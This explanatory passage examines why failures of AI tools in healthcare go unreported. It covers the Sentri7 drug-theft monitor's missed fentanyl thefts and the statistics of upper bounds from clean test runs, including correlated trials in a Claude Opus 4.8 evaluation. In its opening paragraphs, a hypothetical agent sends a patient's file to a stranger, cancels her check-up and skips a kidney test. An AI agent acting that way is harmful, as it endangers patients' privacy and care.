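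If Adler's agent sent her file to a stranger, the practice would normally have to tell her. Most of the other failures in her case would go unreported under all three schemes. Suppose the agent closes her registration and cancels her next check-up. No data has gone to the wrong person, and software that only handles a practice's administration is not a medical device under US law. The practice could tell ECRI, but it might just as easily restore her registration and apologise without reporting the failure.

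The skipped kidney test is even harder to capture. There is no injury to report unless Adler is harmed. Even then, her doctor's office would have no duty to report it to the FDA, and a manufacturer would have one only if the agent counted as a device and the company learned of the injury. A report to ECRI would require someone to notice the missing test and connect it with the agent. Near misses are also hard to capture, since a nurse who corrects a false diagnosis in a draft will usually move on without reporting it.

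### A failure in a nurse's disciplinary file

A failure at Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, became public without anyone reporting it as a software failure. The hospital used a program called Sentri7 to detect staff who steal drugs. The program compares records from electronic medicine cabinets with patients' charts and flags suspicious patterns. It is monitoring software with an AI component, not a clinical agent, but no different rules would have applied to an agent.

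According to CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, a nurse anaesthetist began in March 2025 to take fentanyl, a powerful opioid, left over from operations. By June he was taking it daily. His colleagues noticed that he was slurring his words and swaying on his feet, and he failed a drug test. The hospital then audited his records and found about five occasions when the AI system Sentri7 had failed to detect missing drugs, along with other discrepancies it should have flagged.

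The public learned of this because the state's nursing board disciplined the nurse. Its order mentioned the software, and the health department published the order in December in a routine batch. Hospitals must report stolen drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration, but those reports are confidential and do not have to mention software. Hospitals also have no duty to disclose that they use such a program or that it has malfunctioned. Three specialists in drug theft told CBS News that they had never seen a public record of a similar failure.

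The cause remains unclear. The board wrote that the program was in an "initial learning phase", but an executive at Wolters Kluwer, the company behind Sentri7, said the program has no such phase. One specialist suspected that the hospital had used the program incorrectly. A second specialist thought such programs work less well in operating theatres, where staff record drugs differently. Neither the hospital nor the company would explain what had happened, so other hospitals with the same program cannot tell whether they have the same problem.

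### When a test finds no failures

In a study published in 2022, researchers ran Sentri7 on two years of data from ten hospitals, and it identified all 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs. The lead researcher worked for the company that owned the program at the time.

A perfect score is still compatible with some failures. If a program misses a proportion p of cases and the cases are independent, it gets n in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

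(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 22 nurses the upper bound is about 13 per cent, so the program could have been missing one thief in eight. Even this is a favourable reading, because somebody had already caught all 22 nurses and the study could not show how well the program would find thieves whom nobody had noticed.

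Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary requests for patients' identities in 14,000 trials. If the trials were independent, the same formula would give an upper bound of 3/14,000, or about 0.02 per cent. But each of the 100 synthetic patients appeared in 140 of those trials. If something in a chart could trigger an unnecessary request, 140 trials with a chart that lacked it would provide little more evidence about that risk than a single trial.

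Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent trials would carry the same information:

Equivalent trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per patient, and ρ is the correlation between trials on the same patient, which is 0 if the trials are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result. The last column applies each upper bound to a practice whose agent handles 50 requests a day.

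| Correlation (ρ) | Equivalent trials | Upper bound (%) | Failures at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,000 | 0.02 | One every three months |
| 0.1 | 940 | 0.3 | One every six days |
| 1 | 100 | 3 | Three every two days |

The experiment cannot show which row is right, because it recorded no failures from which to estimate a correlation. The scribe audit gives a rough idea of what is plausible. Fox and colleagues' confidence interval widened slightly when they allowed for several notes coming from one consultation instead of treating every note as independent, which implies a correlation of a little under 0.1. Different software doing a different task could behave differently.

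Besides sharing patients, all 14,000 trials used the same five clinical questions. If unnecessary requests depend mainly on the question, the test is closer to five trials than to 14,000, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45 per cent on the rate of such requests. None of these formulas accounts for differences between synthetic and real charts. Spreading the same number of trials over thousands of patients and hundreds of questions would have supported a much stronger claim with a similar amount of computation.

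A clinic could collect such evidence from its own work, but slowly. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 requests, Adler's practice would need about 30,000 independent requests without a failure. At 50 a day, that would take 600 working days, during which the practice could not change the agent. Someone would also have to check every trajectory, because an unnoticed failure would count as a success.
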